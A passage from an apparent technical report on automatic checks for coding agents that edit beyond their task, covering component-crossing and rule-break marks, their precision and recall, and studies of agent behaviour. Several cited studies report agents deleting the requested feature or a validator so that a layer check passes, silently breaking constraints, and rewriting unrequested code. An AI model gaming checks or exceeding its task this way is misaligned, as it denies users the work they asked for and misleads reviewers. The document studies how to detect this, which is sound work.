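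For the rounding bug, the issue text suggests `web`, while the label and the failing test suggest `orders`. Allowing changes to both components avoids wrongly flagging the agent if the fault is in the page, but it also allows an agent to rewrite the page. Storing the evidence with the estimate lets a reviewer see that only the wording of the issue supports `web`.

### Component crossings under three allowed sets

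With a map and an estimate, the check itself is a subtraction of sets:

crossings = edited components − allowed components.

The edited components are those of all the files that the change adds, deletes or modifies, including both the old and the new location of a moved file. What counts as allowed is a choice, and there are three plausible versions:

- **Task only:** the task components and nothing else.
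- **Task plus imports:** the task components and every component that they may import.
- **Task plus followers:** the task components and any component whose code must change because the task changed an interface it uses. An interface here is whatever other code relies on, such as a function's name and arguments.

For changes A to D, the task is the rounding fix and the only task component is `orders`. We need a task that requires changes across the project to show where the versions differ. Suppose `common` contains a function `round_money(amount)` that each of the other four components calls. The shop starts selling in Japan, where prices have no decimals, and a developer asks for the function to take a required currency argument.

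- **Change E** turns the function into `round_money(amount, currency)` and updates every call to it. The only task component is `common`, but the change edits all five.

| Change | Edited components | Task only | Task plus imports | Task plus followers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | `orders` | none | none | none |
| B | `orders`, `catalog` | `catalog` | none | `catalog` |
| C | `orders`, `billing` | `billing` | none | `billing` |
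| D | `orders` | none | none | none |
| E | all five | `web`, `orders`, `billing`, `catalog` | `web`, `orders`, `billing`, `catalog` | none |

The task-only version catches B and C but reports four false crossings for E, whose agent did what the developer requested. An agent trained against these marks would learn to leave the old calls broken, or to add a second function instead of changing the first.

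If the check allowed edits to any component that `orders` may import, it would accept a fix to a faulty helper in `common`. It would also pass B and C, because `orders` may import `billing` and `catalog`. Import rules cover only the use of a component, so they don't authorize an agent to rewrite it. Restricting the allowed set to components that `orders` already imports wouldn't help, because it imports both. In a tangled project, the set can include most components. When Shopify first analyzed its main application, every component depended on more than half of the others. With 37 components, the number Shopify reported in the same post, the check would allow edits to at least 19 besides the task's own.

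The import version also fails on E, because `common` is at the bottom of the stack and may import nothing. Imports run down the stack from `web` to `common`, but changing an interface in `common` can affect the components above it, up to `web`. Adding every component that imports `common` would fix E but allow far too much elsewhere. As Shayanfar and colleagues point out, import counts don't establish that any particular dependent module has to change.

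The followers version needs evidence that the old code stopped working:

```
allowed = task components

repeat:
    trial = starting commit
            + the agent's edits in allowed components
    run the compiler, the type checker and the tests on trial
    for each old use of a changed interface that now fails:
        add its component to allowed
until a round adds nothing
```

For E, the trial contains the new `round_money` and all the old calls, which fail because they don't pass a currency, so the first round adds the other four components. More rounds are needed when the change spreads in steps, for example if a function in `catalog` also has to take a currency and `web` calls that function. For C, `orders` gains a new rounding function, but no old code used it, so nothing in `billing` fails and the crossing still counts. Java's compiler finds most failures like those in E. Python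 projects depend on type annotations and good tests to find them, and a call that neither covers would appear not to need the update.

Which components belong in the estimate depends on exactly what the developer asked for. If the agent had made the currency optional, with dollars as the default, all the old calls would still work, and the edits to the other four components would count as crossings. That count would be correct if the developer wanted only the new option. But if they wanted every price in the shop to use it, the estimate should include all five components from the start.

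An agent can widen this allowed set itself. If it renames `order_total` to `compute_total` during the rounding fix, the pages in `web` fail and `web` becomes an allowed component, although nobody asked for the rename. The program should therefore list changed interfaces separately and let them add followers only if the task called for the change. Any edit within an allowed component also passes, so an agent working on E could rewrite the cache in `catalog` while updating a call there. Comparing edits with the lines that failed in the trial, instead of with whole components, would expose most of this extra work.

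None of this helps when the estimate is wrong. If the rounding fault was in `common` and the estimate was `orders`, the followers version marks the correct fix. A program can test the mark by undoing the edits in the marked component and rerunning the task's tests. Goel and colleagues use this method to decide whether a block of code was needed. If the totals go wrong again, the edit was necessary and the program can drop the mark.

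Tests that still pass are weaker evidence. Judged by tests alone, 33% of the code blocks in developers' own patches on SWE-bench Verified were unneeded. The figure fell to 3% under a stricter check that also counts a block as needed if it changes behavior in the same way as the developer's patch. Because that check counts almost any behavior change the developers made as needed, the true figure is probably somewhere in between.

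### How often people's changes span components

A check that expects one component per task will be wrong about as often as ordinary tasks need more than one. The most direct measurement of how often that happens comes from Bouwers and colleagues, who studied ten open-source Java systems with an average history of six years. They treated top-level packages as components, left out test and demo code, and called a commit local if all its changes were in one component. To compare the share of local commits with various architecture measures, they divided each history into periods during which a given measure stayed the same.

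The data include 21,428 commits from 59 periods in which the number of components stayed constant. In the median period, 83% of commits were local, meaning that they edited only one component. The other measures gave medians of 84% to 86%. A check that allowed only one component per commit would therefore have flagged about one commit in six or seven in a typical period. Local shares ranged from 18% to 100%, so a team would do better to count its own commits than to rely on the median.

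The local share had no significant relationship with the number of components, but it did with the percentage of code hidden inside them, meaning code that neither used other components nor was used by them (rank correlation 0.47). Legitimate work is therefore likely to cross component boundaries more often in a project whose components expose most of their code.

These figures probably understate how many tasks span components. Large packages hide some of the spread, and a developer who commits the work on each component separately turns one wide task into several local commits. Bouwers and colleagues acknowledge that developers do this, and that they also sometimes commit several fixes together. Shopify's experience suggests that the problem can be worse in a large company's code. Even after it had sorted its application into components, small changes in functionality often required edits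 to several of them. It was building a tool to count the components in each pull request, but the post gives no results.

Pull requests are closer to whole tasks. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026) compared 6,135 closed pull requests by people with 31,268 by agents, mostly from the first half of 2025. The median human pull request changed four files in two directories, compared with three files in one directory for agents. A directory here is the folder that directly contains a file, which is smaller than most components. A test in its own folder therefore counts as a second directory. The agents also did more documentation and testing work, so their narrower changes don't show that they kept to their tasks better.

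*Investigating and Recommending Co-Changed Entities for JavaScript Programs* (2021) reports that between 41% and 52% of commits in ten projects edited more than one code entity, such as a function or class. A commit that edits code in two components must edit at least two entities, so the share of commits spanning components in these projects can't be higher than that.

Some commits change many parts of a codebase because they contain more than one job, which researchers call tangling. Herbold and colleagues examined 3,498 commits that fixed 2,328 bugs in 28 Java projects. Four people independently labeled each of the 289,904 changed lines, and a label counted if at least three of them agreed. Only 17% to 32% of the changes corrected the bug, and most of the rest were tests, documentation and the like. Within production code the share was 66% to 87%, and the remainder included refactoring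 and unrelated improvements. The labelers reached no agreement on 14.3% of production lines, mostly because they disagreed about whether a change was part of the fix.

Herbold and colleagues also review earlier counts of tangling. Nguyen and colleagues found 297 tangled commits among 1,296 bug fixes in eight projects. Kochhar and colleagues found that 140 of 498 file changes in bug-fix commits had not helped correct the bug. Herzig and Zeller estimated that at least 15% of bug fixes were tangled, but they couldn't classify 2,498 of their 3,047 commits. None of these studies counted components, so we can't tell how many tangled edits crossed a boundary. They do show that using a developer's patch to estimate a task's components for training data will sometimes permit edits that the issue never required.

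Agents' pull requests may combine purposes more often than people's. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found more than one purpose in 85 of 213 agent pull requests (39.9%), compared with 12.2% of human ones. Some of the difference is harmless, because adding tests to a feature counts as a second purpose.

Changes that span several components deserve some attention even when the task needed them. Kouroshfar and colleagues counted how often each file changed together with files in other components, and how many bug fixes it received in the following three months. In most of their comparisons across seven Java projects, changes that crossed components were more strongly associated with later bugs than changes within one component. For Hadoop, where the system's key developers had confirmed the map of files to components, the coefficient was 1.80 for changes across components and 0.94 for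 changes within one. The exceptions came from maps based on top-level packages, including Camel's oversized one. This is a correlation, and difficult work may cause both the wide changes and the bugs.

Someone preparing training data can remove the most doubtful commits before estimating task components from the rest. *ModularityCheck* (2015), a tool that groups classes by how often they change together, drops commits linked to several issues and commits that touch too many packages, with a default limit of ten. The first filter removes openly tangled work with little loss of useful data. In a large enough project, the second also removes changes like E, so the agent's training data would contain few correct changes that had to reach the whole project.

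## Measuring how often the marks are right

With the rules, a component map and an estimate of the task components, a program can attach one mark to an agent's change for a new rule break and another for a component crossing. Both marks are indirect signs of overreach, so before relying on either, a team needs to know how often it matches the judgment of someone who has read the task and the change.

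### Precision and recall

Suppose that a person labels every change as "within the task" or "beyond the task". For either mark, let TP be the number of marked changes that went beyond the task, FP the number of marked changes that stayed within it, and FN the number of unmarked changes that went beyond it. Then

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN).

Precision is the share of marked changes that went beyond the task, and recall is the share of changes beyond the task that were marked. In the rounding example, B and C went beyond the task. The rule-break mark picks out C and D, so its precision and recall are both one half. The crossing mark, with `orders` as the estimate, picks out B and C, so it scores 1 on both. Adding the currency change E would lower the crossing mark's precision to two thirds if the check allowed only the task components. Adding a change like the astropy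 patch instead would lower its recall to two thirds, because that patch's unrequested `read()` method was in the module that the issue named.

The scores depend on how the labelers define scope. If a project's standing rules count as part of every task, D also went beyond its task, and the rule-break mark's precision rises to 1. Every correctly detected rule break is a correct mark under that definition, so a study that uses it can't show whether rule breaks indicate unrequested work.

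The number of false marks also depends on the unit we count. Change E produces one if we count changes but four if we count components. A reviewer deciding which pull requests to read closely needs the count by change, and someone deciding which part of a change to remove needs the count by component.

### New rule breaks in real commits

Ghimire and Damian provide the best count of new rule breaks. They looked at every commit that came after a rule was written and changed at least one file the rule covered. They counted a commit as agent-assisted if its message, its author's account or its pull request showed a trace of an agent, such as a line naming Claude as co-author.

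| | Agent-assisted commits | Other commits |
|---|---|---|
| Could have broken a rule | 1,728 | 5,752 |
| Flagged by the program | 7 | 23 |
| Confirmed by a person | 5 | 9 |
| Confirmed breaks per commit | 0.29% | 0.16% |

Agent-assisted commits had breaks at about 1.8 times the rate of other commits, but 14 breaks in 7,480 commits are too few to show a real difference. Comparing commits within the same projects gave an odds ratio of 2.6, where 1 would mean no difference, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 10.2 (p = 0.21). Of the 51 projects with both kinds of commit, only eight had any confirmed break. Leaving out one project at a time gave ratios from 1.9 to 5.4. Ghimire and Damian estimate that a firm answer would take about 54,000 commits, or roughly 100 confirmed breaks. Agents also seemed less likely to repair old breaks. They assisted with only two of the 29 commits that removed forbidden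 imports, compared with about seven expected if the rates were equal.

The comparison group contains some undetected agent work, which would make the two groups look more alike. Ghimire and Damian found agent traces in three of 53 sampled commits that their program had classed as "other".

The commits also come from one branch of each project, presumably the main one in most cases. If a reviewer caught a forbidden import and the agent removed it before the team combined the pull request into a single commit, that branch would not show the violation. Agents may therefore break rules more often in the changes they first submit than these commits show, and those first changes are the ones a reviewer would want marked.

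The program may also have missed some breaks. Ghimire and Damian read 100 unflagged commits and found none, but that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. A 3% rate across the 7,450 unflagged commits would mean more than 220 missed breaks, compared with the 14 they confirmed. The real number is probably much lower, but the sample is too small to establish the program's recall, even for detecting rule breaks.

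None of these labels show whether a commit went beyond its task. Besides the GUI toolkit import, the confirmed agent-assisted breaks either used a UI library directly instead of through the project's wrapper or bypassed required import aliases. These all seem similar to change D, where the agent did the requested work in a forbidden way. If that is typical, most rule-break marks would be false alarms about scope, even when they correctly identify a broken rule.

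### A ceiling on what rule breaks can catch

Even without scope labels, we can work out the highest recall that rule breaks could have. Let s be the share of agents' changes that go beyond their task and b the share that add a rule break. Recall is highest if every break occurs in an overreaching change, so

recall ≤ b / s.

We don't know s, the share of agent changes that go beyond their task. As an illustration, if it were 10%, 100 out of 1,000 changes would go beyond their task. At a rate of 0.29%, about three of the 1,000 would break a rule. Even if all three were among those 100, a reviewer who relied on the rule-break mark would miss about 97 of the 100.

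This ceiling depends on the assumed share of changes that went too far. It would be 6% if that share were 5%, and 1% if it were 30%. The value of b is also uncertain because it is based on five commits. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.1% to 0.7%, so the ceiling would be at most 7% with s at 10%. If reviewers had removed nine out of ten breaks before merging, b would be 2.9% for newly submitted changes and the ceiling would be 29%.

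A project with more rules could do better. The projects in this study had only 1.6 checkable rules each on average, while the layers contract for `shop` forbids 11 of the 20 possible dependencies between components. A pull request may also contain several commits, each of which could break a rule. A team can measure its own b before labeling any changes by running the before-and-after comparison on its last few hundred agent changes. If 2% of them add a break, the mark can find at most a fifth of the overreach at s = 10%.

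### Precision of component crossings

Crossings are much more common than rule breaks, so their recall has a higher ceiling, but they also produce more false marks. Let r be the recall of the crossing mark and f the share of changes within their task that it marks anyway. Then

precision = s × r / (s × r + (1 − s) × f).

In this example, 10% of changes go too far (s), the check marks 40% of those (r), and it also marks 15% of the changes that don't go too far (f). All three figures are assumptions, but 15% is close to what Bouwers and colleagues' data suggest for a check that allows one component per change, since 17% of commits in their median period edited more than one component. In 1,000 changes, the check would mark 40 of the 100 that went too far and 135 of the 900 that didn't. Its precision, the share of marked changes that did go too far, would be 40/175, or 23%.

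| Assumption changed | Correct marks | False marks | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 135 | 23% |
| Overreach in 5% of changes | 20 | 143 | 12% |
| Overreach in 20% of changes | 80 | 120 | 40% |
| Recall of 80% | 80 | 135 | 37% |
| False marks on 5% of in-scope changes | 40 | 45 | 47% |
| False marks on 1% of in-scope changes | 40 | 9 | 82% |

Doubling recall raises precision as much as halving the number of false marks. But even 100% recall would give a precision of only 43%, while the number of false marks can keep falling. To reach 80% precision with the other assumptions unchanged, the check could wrongly mark only about one in 90 in-scope changes. The list of shared files and the allowance for updating callers are therefore worth the effort even if they don't help catch more overreach.

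The assumptions also affect each other. If a team allows both `web` and `orders` for the rounding bug because the issue mentions the order page, false marks fall, but recall falls too. If f drops to 5% and r to 30%, precision is 40%.

If 23% of marked changes go beyond the task, a marked change is more than twice as likely to do so as one picked at random. That is enough to help a reviewer decide what to read first, but the other 77% of marked changes would contain nothing beyond the task.

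### Undoing edits to see whether they were needed

Measurements could replace some of these assumptions. Goel and colleagues undid each block of a patch in turn and counted a block as needed if the task's tests then failed.

In their example, an issue asks for `parse_date("")` to return `None` instead of raising an error. An agent submits four blocks: a type check, the fix, a renamed variable and a debug logging line. The test fails only when the fix is undone, so only one of the four blocks is needed.

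The 18 models worked through GitHub's Copilot command-line agent and produced 6,728 patches for SWE-bench Verified and 932 for DeepSWE. On SWE-bench Verified, an average of 88.7% of the code blocks in an agent's patch were needed, compared with 86.4% in a developer's. Eleven models left less unneeded code than the developers, four showed no clear difference, and three versions of Gemini Flash left more. On DeepSWE, the averages were 79.7% for agents and 78.5% for developers.

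Whether agents or developers score higher depends on what counts as needed. For the stricter check, a language model writes short scripts that call the changed code. The program runs them on the agent's patch, on the same patch with one block undone, and on the developer's patch. If undoing the block changes the behavior in a way that the developer's patch doesn't share, the block counts as needed even though no test covers it. This check raised the developers' average to 97.0% and the agents' to 92.5%, so the agents went from 2.3 percentage points ahead to 4.5 behind.

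The stricter check favors developers because it uses their own patch as the standard. A third version, which counts any change in behavior as needed, put agents slightly ahead again, at 97.8% to 97.0%. We can't tell from this evidence whether agents or developers write more unneeded code.

The averages also overstate how tidy both groups' patches are, because a patch with only one code block automatically scores 100%, and half of the developers' patches had only one. In patches with several blocks, only about 75% of the agents' blocks and 73% of the developers' were needed to pass the tests.

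Goel and colleagues checked their verdicts against the location of each block. Of the 3,753 blocks flagged as unneeded by the tests, 43% were outside every function that the developer's patch had touched. These made up 62% of all the outside blocks. Block size predicted whether a block was outside no better than chance.

The other 57% of the flagged blocks touched functions that the developer had also changed, so these blocks are in components that the developer's patch edited. A program that takes the task components from that patch can't mark any of them as crossings. It would also miss some of the remaining 43%, since a block can be outside the developer's functions but in the same component. The assumed recall of 40% therefore looks too high for single blocks. Recall could be higher for whole changes, because one crossing is enough to mark a change that contains several unneeded blocks.

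Other results suggest that many unneeded blocks are close to the fix. Agents wrote 83% of the unneeded blocks in steps that Goel and colleagues classed as writing the fix, and about 4% while exploring or debugging. An agent that adds an extra guard while repairing `orders` will often put it in `orders`.

### Unneeded edits and out-of-scope edits

A block can be unneeded to pass the tests but still within the task. If a developer asks for correct totals on orders and refunds but the tests cover only orders, undoing the refund fix changes no test result. Goel and colleagues ran their behavior scripts on 3,559 agent blocks that weren't needed to pass the tests. For 1,263 of them (35%), the developer's patch behaved like the agent's full patch, so the developer had apparently wanted the block's behavior. For another 1,586 (45%), the developer's patch behaved like the agent's patch without the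 block, which makes these blocks better candidates for overreach.

Conversely, a block can seem needed even though nobody asked for it. Suppose the cache rewrite in change B has two blocks, one that stores prices in a new format and one that reads them. Undoing either one alone breaks `catalog`, so both look needed. Undoing both restores the old cache, and the order totals are still right.

Undoing all the edits in a crossed component at once avoids this problem. Researchers could use the existing benchmark patches to test crossings this way:

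1. Assign each project's source files to components, and take the task components from the developer's patch.
2. Find the component crossings in each agent's patch, leaving out edits to tests.
3. For each crossed component, undo all of the agent's edits there and rerun the tests and the behavior scripts.
4. Confirm the crossing if the tests still pass and the developer's patch doesn't share the behavior that was lost.

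This would confirm the crossings into `catalog` in B and `billing` in C, but reject the one into `web` in change E, because the old calls to `round_money` would fail without a currency. The share of crossings confirmed would estimate the mark's precision, and the share of unneeded blocks that lie in crossed components would estimate its recall. Both estimates would apply to unneeded edits, not out-of-scope ones.

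The procedure accepts any design that the agent's fix depends on. If an agent puts a new rounding function in `common` when it could have gone in `orders`, undoing the edit to `common` breaks the fix, so the crossing looks necessary. A reviewer might still have objected to it, so people have to judge these cases.

### How agents handle structural constraints

New rule breaks might be rare because agents respect boundaries, or because their tasks seldom lead them to one. An agent can respect a boundary on purpose only if it knows the boundary exists. *Theory of Code Space* (Sapunov, 2026) tested how much of a project's structure agents discover without being told. Six models explored three generated Python projects of 27 to 30 modules. Each could take 20 actions, such as opening a file, and regularly had to report the dependencies it knew about. GPT-5.3-Codex reported 60% of the real dependencies,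 and 78% of those it reported were right. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported 50%, and 98% of those it reported were right. Gemini 3 Flash reported only 8% of the real dependencies.

Each project also contained 15 or 16 planted constraints, including forbidden dependencies. Claude scored 0.78 at identifying them, GPT 0.74 and Gemini 3 Flash 0.13, on a measure that combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. These scores depend heavily on the wording of the prompt, since all the models scored zero with an earlier version that explained the answer format less fully. Sapunov also ran each model only once per project, and stronger models have appeared since. Still, the results suggest caution about asking a model to estimate the task components after a brief look at the code, because it may know only part of the architecture.

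Stating the constraints doesn't guarantee good results either. In *Constraint decay*, Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026) had agents build the same web service from scratch. They first prescribed only the web framework, then added up to three more requirements: four layers with one-way dependencies, a particular database, and a particular library for accessing it. They tested the service's behavior with 291 checks. Eight combinations of agent and model passed more than half of these checks when only the framework was prescribed. Their average pass rate fell by 30 percentage points once all three requirements were added. Ghimire and Damian cite this drop as 27 points, but the original paper gives 30.

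That figure measures how well the finished service worked. A separate program checked the layers by scanning the imports, so the drop doesn't show how often agents broke the layer rule. The layers weren't always what caused the trouble. For four combinations, Dente and colleagues added the layers first and on their own:

| Agent and model | Checks passed, framework only | Checks passed, with layers |
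|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, MiniMax-M2.5 | 95.6% | 97.0% |
| Mini-SWE-Agent, MiniMax-M2.5 | 88.6% | 92.5% |
| Mini-SWE-Agent, Kimi-K2.5 | 85.4% | 70.9% |
| Mini-SWE-Agent, GPT-5.2 | 78.2% | 49.3% |

Across the whole study, mistakes in how agents stored and retrieved data caused about 45% of the logic failures.

*Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (Canedo, 2026) describes an assignment that pushed agents towards breaking a rule. They had to build a system in which services could communicate only through a shared event channel. When a user commented on a task, the system had to notify the person assigned to it, but the comment service didn't have that person's identity and the rules prevented it from querying the task service. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked from a prose description, it sometimes passed the data through another part of the system and sometimes silently broke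 a constraint. The notification was part of the assignment, so this is another case like change D.

The automatic check in Canedo's experiment reported no violations in those prose trials. A language model that judged the code caught problems the check missed, and the reverse also happened. Over the whole experiment, the model's scores for how well the code followed the constraints correlated only weakly with the automatic results (r = 0.21). Someone validating a boundary mark therefore shouldn't assume that a model's judgment and an import check measure the same thing.

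Evidence from established projects is more reassuring. In *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption*, Larsen and Moghaddam (2026) compared 74 open-source Java projects that had adopted coding agents with 77 similar projects that hadn't. They counted architectural smells, which are suspicious patterns in the dependency graph, such as cycles or components with too many dependencies in both directions. In the six months after adoption, the number of smells barely changed relative to the comparison group (+1.1%, p = 0.82), while the amount of code grew by 12.8%. The new code apparently didn't make the existing structure more tangled.

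Smells are defined by general patterns rather than by the team's decisions, so a smell isn't a rule break. The count also doesn't measure whether an agent stayed within scope, since an agent could rewrite a cache that nobody had mentioned without creating a cycle. But the study does show how a rate can mislead. Smells per thousand lines fell by 6.7%, only because the projects had more code. Rule breaks per changed line could likewise make agents look careful if they write long patches, and breaks per commit, which Ghimire and Damian report, could make them look careless if their commits are larger than people's.

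### A study that would score the marks

We found no study that checks boundary marks against human labels of whether edits were in scope. Ghimire and Damian had people confirm that rules were broken, but not judge whether the edits belonged to the task. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* has a label for extra edits but doesn't compare it with component boundaries. Goel and colleagues prepared a protocol for people to label 80 blocks as required, over-editing or unsure, but haven't carried it out.

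A suitable study would start with agents' changes as first submitted, before reviewers have removed anything. For each change, it would need the task text, the starting commit, and an estimate of the task components by someone or something that hasn't seen the change. The program would then compute both marks and hide them from the labelers.

A purely random sample would contain almost no rule breaks. At 0.29%, labeling 1,000 changes would turn up about three. It is better to divide the changes into groups by their marks and sample each group separately. Suppose that a company has 10,000 agent changes:

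| Group | Changes | Labeled | Labeled as beyond the task | Estimated total beyond the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New rule break | 30 | 30 | 9 | 9 |
| Crossing, no rule break | 1,700 | 300 | 70 | 397 |
| No mark | 8,270 | 400 | 24 | 496 |

The numbers in the last two columns are invented to show the calculation. The rule-break mark would have a precision of 9/30, or 30%, and a recall of 9/902, or 1%. Excluding the small first group, the crossing mark would have a precision of 23% and a recall of 397/893, or 44%.

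The recall estimate depends mainly on the changes without marks, because each overreaching change found in that sample represents about 21 in the company's records. Finding 24 overreaching changes in 400 is consistent with a true rate between about 4% and 9%, which puts the recall between 35% and 54%. Most of the labeling budget should therefore go to changes without marks. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), a study of pull request reviews, reports an even wider range for its smallest projects. The validation sample for agents' pull requests in those projects contained one miss, and the recall estimate of 53% had an interval from 23% to 100%.

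Two people should independently label each change as a whole and each component it edits. A third person can settle disagreements. Where possible, one labeler should be the developer who wrote the request, since only they know what they meant by it. The instructions should specify whether breaking a standing rule counts as leaving the task, and should keep scope separate from correctness. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* doesn't separate the two, so a patch that failed and also went outside the task wouldn't get the label for extra edits.

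A small pilot can reveal gaps in the labeling instructions. When Ghimire and Damian had two language-model labelers look for missed rule breaks, the labelers at first agreed on only 78% of the cases, because the instructions didn't cover situations such as dynamic loading. After a revision, they agreed on 95%.

If researchers save time by showing labelers a model's suggestions, they should reverse some on purpose and count how many the labelers correct. In *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, four labelers caught 46 of 52 reversed suggestions. Without such a test, high agreement may only mean that the labelers accepted what they were shown.

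A team should also compare the marks with simpler signs, such as the number of changed lines or edited folders. If counting folders finds as much overreach at the same precision, the team doesn't need to maintain a component map for this purpose.

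## Using the marks as feedback, labels or rewards

A team can use marks for rule breaks and component crossings in four ways, and the same mistake has a different cost in each.

| Use | Cost of a false mark | Cost of a missed one |
|---|---|---|
| Message to the agent while it works | Another round of work, or the loss of an edit that the task needed | Small, unless the agent treats a clean result as approval |
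| Flag for a reviewer | A few minutes of reading | The reviewer skims a change that needed attention |
| Label on training data | A wrong example that stays in the data | Overreach that the data present as good work |
| Term in a reward | Repeated pressure to avoid legitimate edits | Repeated pressure towards overreach that the check can't detect |

An agent or a reviewer can look at the code and dismiss a false mark. In training, nobody checks most cases, and the process reinforces whatever raises the score, including behavior that scores well only because the check is wrong. Under the assumptions in the last section, only 23% of crossing marks were correct. That may be good enough for asking the agent a question, but it's far too low for a reward.

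### Messages about broken rules

*Fixed or Deleted?* (Wynter, 2026) is the most detailed test of such messages, but it evaluates CodeAssure, a checker that Wynter's company sells. Anyone can download the outcome of every run and recompute the statistics, but the agents' edits and the scoring rules are available only under a confidentiality agreement.

The experiment used 30 pull requests, each adding a small feature to one of ten open-source projects. Wynter planted 31 defects in 25 of them and left five correct. Three Claude models then worked on each pull request five times with only an instruction to review it and fix any problems, and five times with the checker's findings. Each finding gave the location of a defect and the goal of the repair, but no patch. An agent with findings could make a second attempt if the checker still reported something.

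| Model | All defects, alone | All defects, with findings | Architecture rules, alone | Architecture rules, with findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 69% | 5 of 45 runs | 35 of 45 runs |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 46% | 90% | 19 of 45 runs | 41 of 45 runs |
| Fable 5.1 | 45% | 93% | 13 of 45 runs | 45 of 45 runs |

The percentages count only repairs that compile and keep the feature. The architecture columns use a looser count that doesn't require the code to compile, so the two halves of the table aren't directly comparable. "Architecture rules" also covers more than dependencies. One violation is a data module that imports a web route, and another is a new command that lacks the test the project requires.

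Much of the gain probably comes from telling the agent the rule. Wynter had configured the checker with each project's rules, including the types that the planted defects broke. Nine free analysis tools without those rules together found only eight of the 31 defects, and comments from GitHub Copilot's default code review didn't significantly change the repair rate. A team with a good import-linter contract could give an agent the same kind of information about layers without buying anything.

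Most of the planted defects were in code that the pull request was supposed to add, so they resemble change D. The experiment is good evidence that agents can repair a change like D once they know the rule, but we can't infer from it whether a message would make an agent withdraw the cache rewrite in B.

An incomplete report from a checker can also make an agent's fixes worse. One pull request had made a parameter compulsory without updating four existing calls, and the checker reported only one of them. In four of the five runs where Haiku received the checker's findings, it fixed that call and stopped. Without the findings, it had repaired the defect every time. An agent given a list of boundary crossings may likewise assume that the list covers all its unrequested edits, so the message should include a warning that there may be others.

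### Agents that delete the feature

An agent can always satisfy a layer rule by deleting the code that breaks it. Fable, working alone, removed the new feature in 44 of its 125 runs on defective pull requests. Sonnet did so in 31 runs and Haiku in 13. Wynter didn't count these removals as repairs, but Fable would have scored 80% instead of 45% if the score had depended only on whether the defect was gone.

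CodeAssure has a separate check that tells the agent when it has deleted a file that the pull request added. Wynter repeated the runs with findings but without this check:

| Model | Feature removed, deletion check on | Feature removed, deletion check off |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 125 runs | 19 of 125 runs |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 2 of 125 runs | 29 of 125 runs |
| Fable 5.1 | 0 of 125 runs | 17 of 125 runs |

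Findings alone barely reduced deletion for Sonnet, and Haiku deleted more often with them than with no help. If we count only repairs that compile, the deletion check raised the repair rate by 15 percentage points for Haiku and 21 for Sonnet. Fable's gain of 8 points could be due to chance.

The check detects missing or emptied files but not missing behavior. Two Python pull requests had a forbidden import between the service layer and the schema layer. In 21 supposed repairs, the agent kept the file but deleted a validator (code that rejects invalid input), and no other code did that validation. The result passed the layering rule even though part of the requested feature was gone.

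An agent that hears only "`orders` may not import `web`" could repair change D in the same way, by deleting the line that rounds the total. The message should therefore state what has to survive:

```
shop/orders/totals.py, line 3: orders may not import web.
Keep the corrected total, but get the rounding without this import.
You may move the helper to common and update its callers in web.
Do not edit the layer rules or their exceptions.
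```

The program then has to update the allowed components and rerun both the task's tests and the boundary check. Moving the helper means editing `common` and `web`, so a crossing check that still allows only `orders` would flag the repair suggested in the first message.

Wynter's five correct pull requests come closest to a test of overreach. Agents that reviewed them without the checker usually edited code that had nothing wrong with it (64% of runs for Haiku, 80% for Fable and 100% for Sonnet). Fable deleted the feature in its remaining runs. With the checker, which reported nothing, no agent edited any code in 75 runs. But agents without the checker were told to review the change and fix any problems, while those with it were told to fix its findings. That narrower instruction could explain the whole difference.

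### Checks generated from context files

Many projects have no checker configuration but do have a context file. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) turns the rules in such a file into checks. It keeps each sentence with the headings above it, so that "use pytest" under "Backend" doesn't become a rule for the whole project. A language model rewrites the sentence as a complete rule, and another writes a program that tests it. Architecture rules become tests on the import graph or on where files are. Other checks cover coding style or intercept forbidden commands before they run.

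The tool produced 788 checks for 12 Python projects and reported 5,435 possible violations in their existing code. People examined a random sample of 384 and judged 82.8% to be real, so about one report in six was false. The sample included all kinds of rules, so the precision for import rules alone could be higher or lower.

Sharma then gave an agent 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a set of real GitHub issues, under three conditions:

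| Feedback to the agent | Patches with no violation | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Context file only | 67.0% | 53.0% |
| Context file and comments from a reviewing model | 50.3% | 52.3% |
| Context file and the generated checks | 88.3% | 57.3% |

The improvement in solved tasks suggests that following the rules didn't hinder the work. It is also stronger evidence than the compliance figures, because it was measured with the benchmark's own tests, whereas the agent in the last row had up to five rounds to satisfy the same checks later used to grade its compliance. When the reviewing model judged the final patches instead, it found no problems in 30% of those written with the checks and 29% of those written with the context file alone.

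The 50.3% needs particular caution. For the patches written with the reviewing model's comments, Sharma reports 151 clean patches and an average of 1.01 problems under both the checks and the reviewing model. Two such different methods are very unlikely to give identical results, so Sharma may have reported the reviewing model's results in both places.

The tasks also predate context files, so a model wrote one for each project from its contributor guides and settings. Real context files are messier, and Ghimire and Damian found that the rules in them often don't describe the code. ContextCov interprets unclear rules strictly. For example, "use pnpm" blocks three other package managers throughout the project. A false message of this kind wastes a little of an agent's time, but a training set built with the same policy would contain many false labels.

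### Teams that run boundary checks in the agent's loop

Several teams have described how they use boundary checks with agents, but none has published how often the checks flag a violation or how often they are right.

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026), by an OpenAI engineer, describes a product for which Codex wrote all the code, about a million lines in five months. Each business area has the same six layers, from data types to user interface, and dependencies may run in only one direction. Shared functions such as login and telemetry come in through a single interface. Custom linters, which Codex also wrote, enforce these rules, and their error messages include repair instructions for the agent.

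Few checks block a merge, because the team finds it easier to correct mistakes later than to wait. People don't have to review pull requests either. The boundaries alone didn't keep the code tidy, because Codex copied poor patterns already in the repository. The engineers spent every Friday cleaning up until recurring agent tasks took over. A change across many parts of the code can be what someone asked for, as it was with these cleanup tasks.

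Böckeler (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, a commentary from the consultancy Thoughtworks, notes that OpenAI has an interest in people believing that AI can maintain code. Böckeler also finds no account of how the team verified what the product does. That seems right to ask about, given Wynter's deleted validators.

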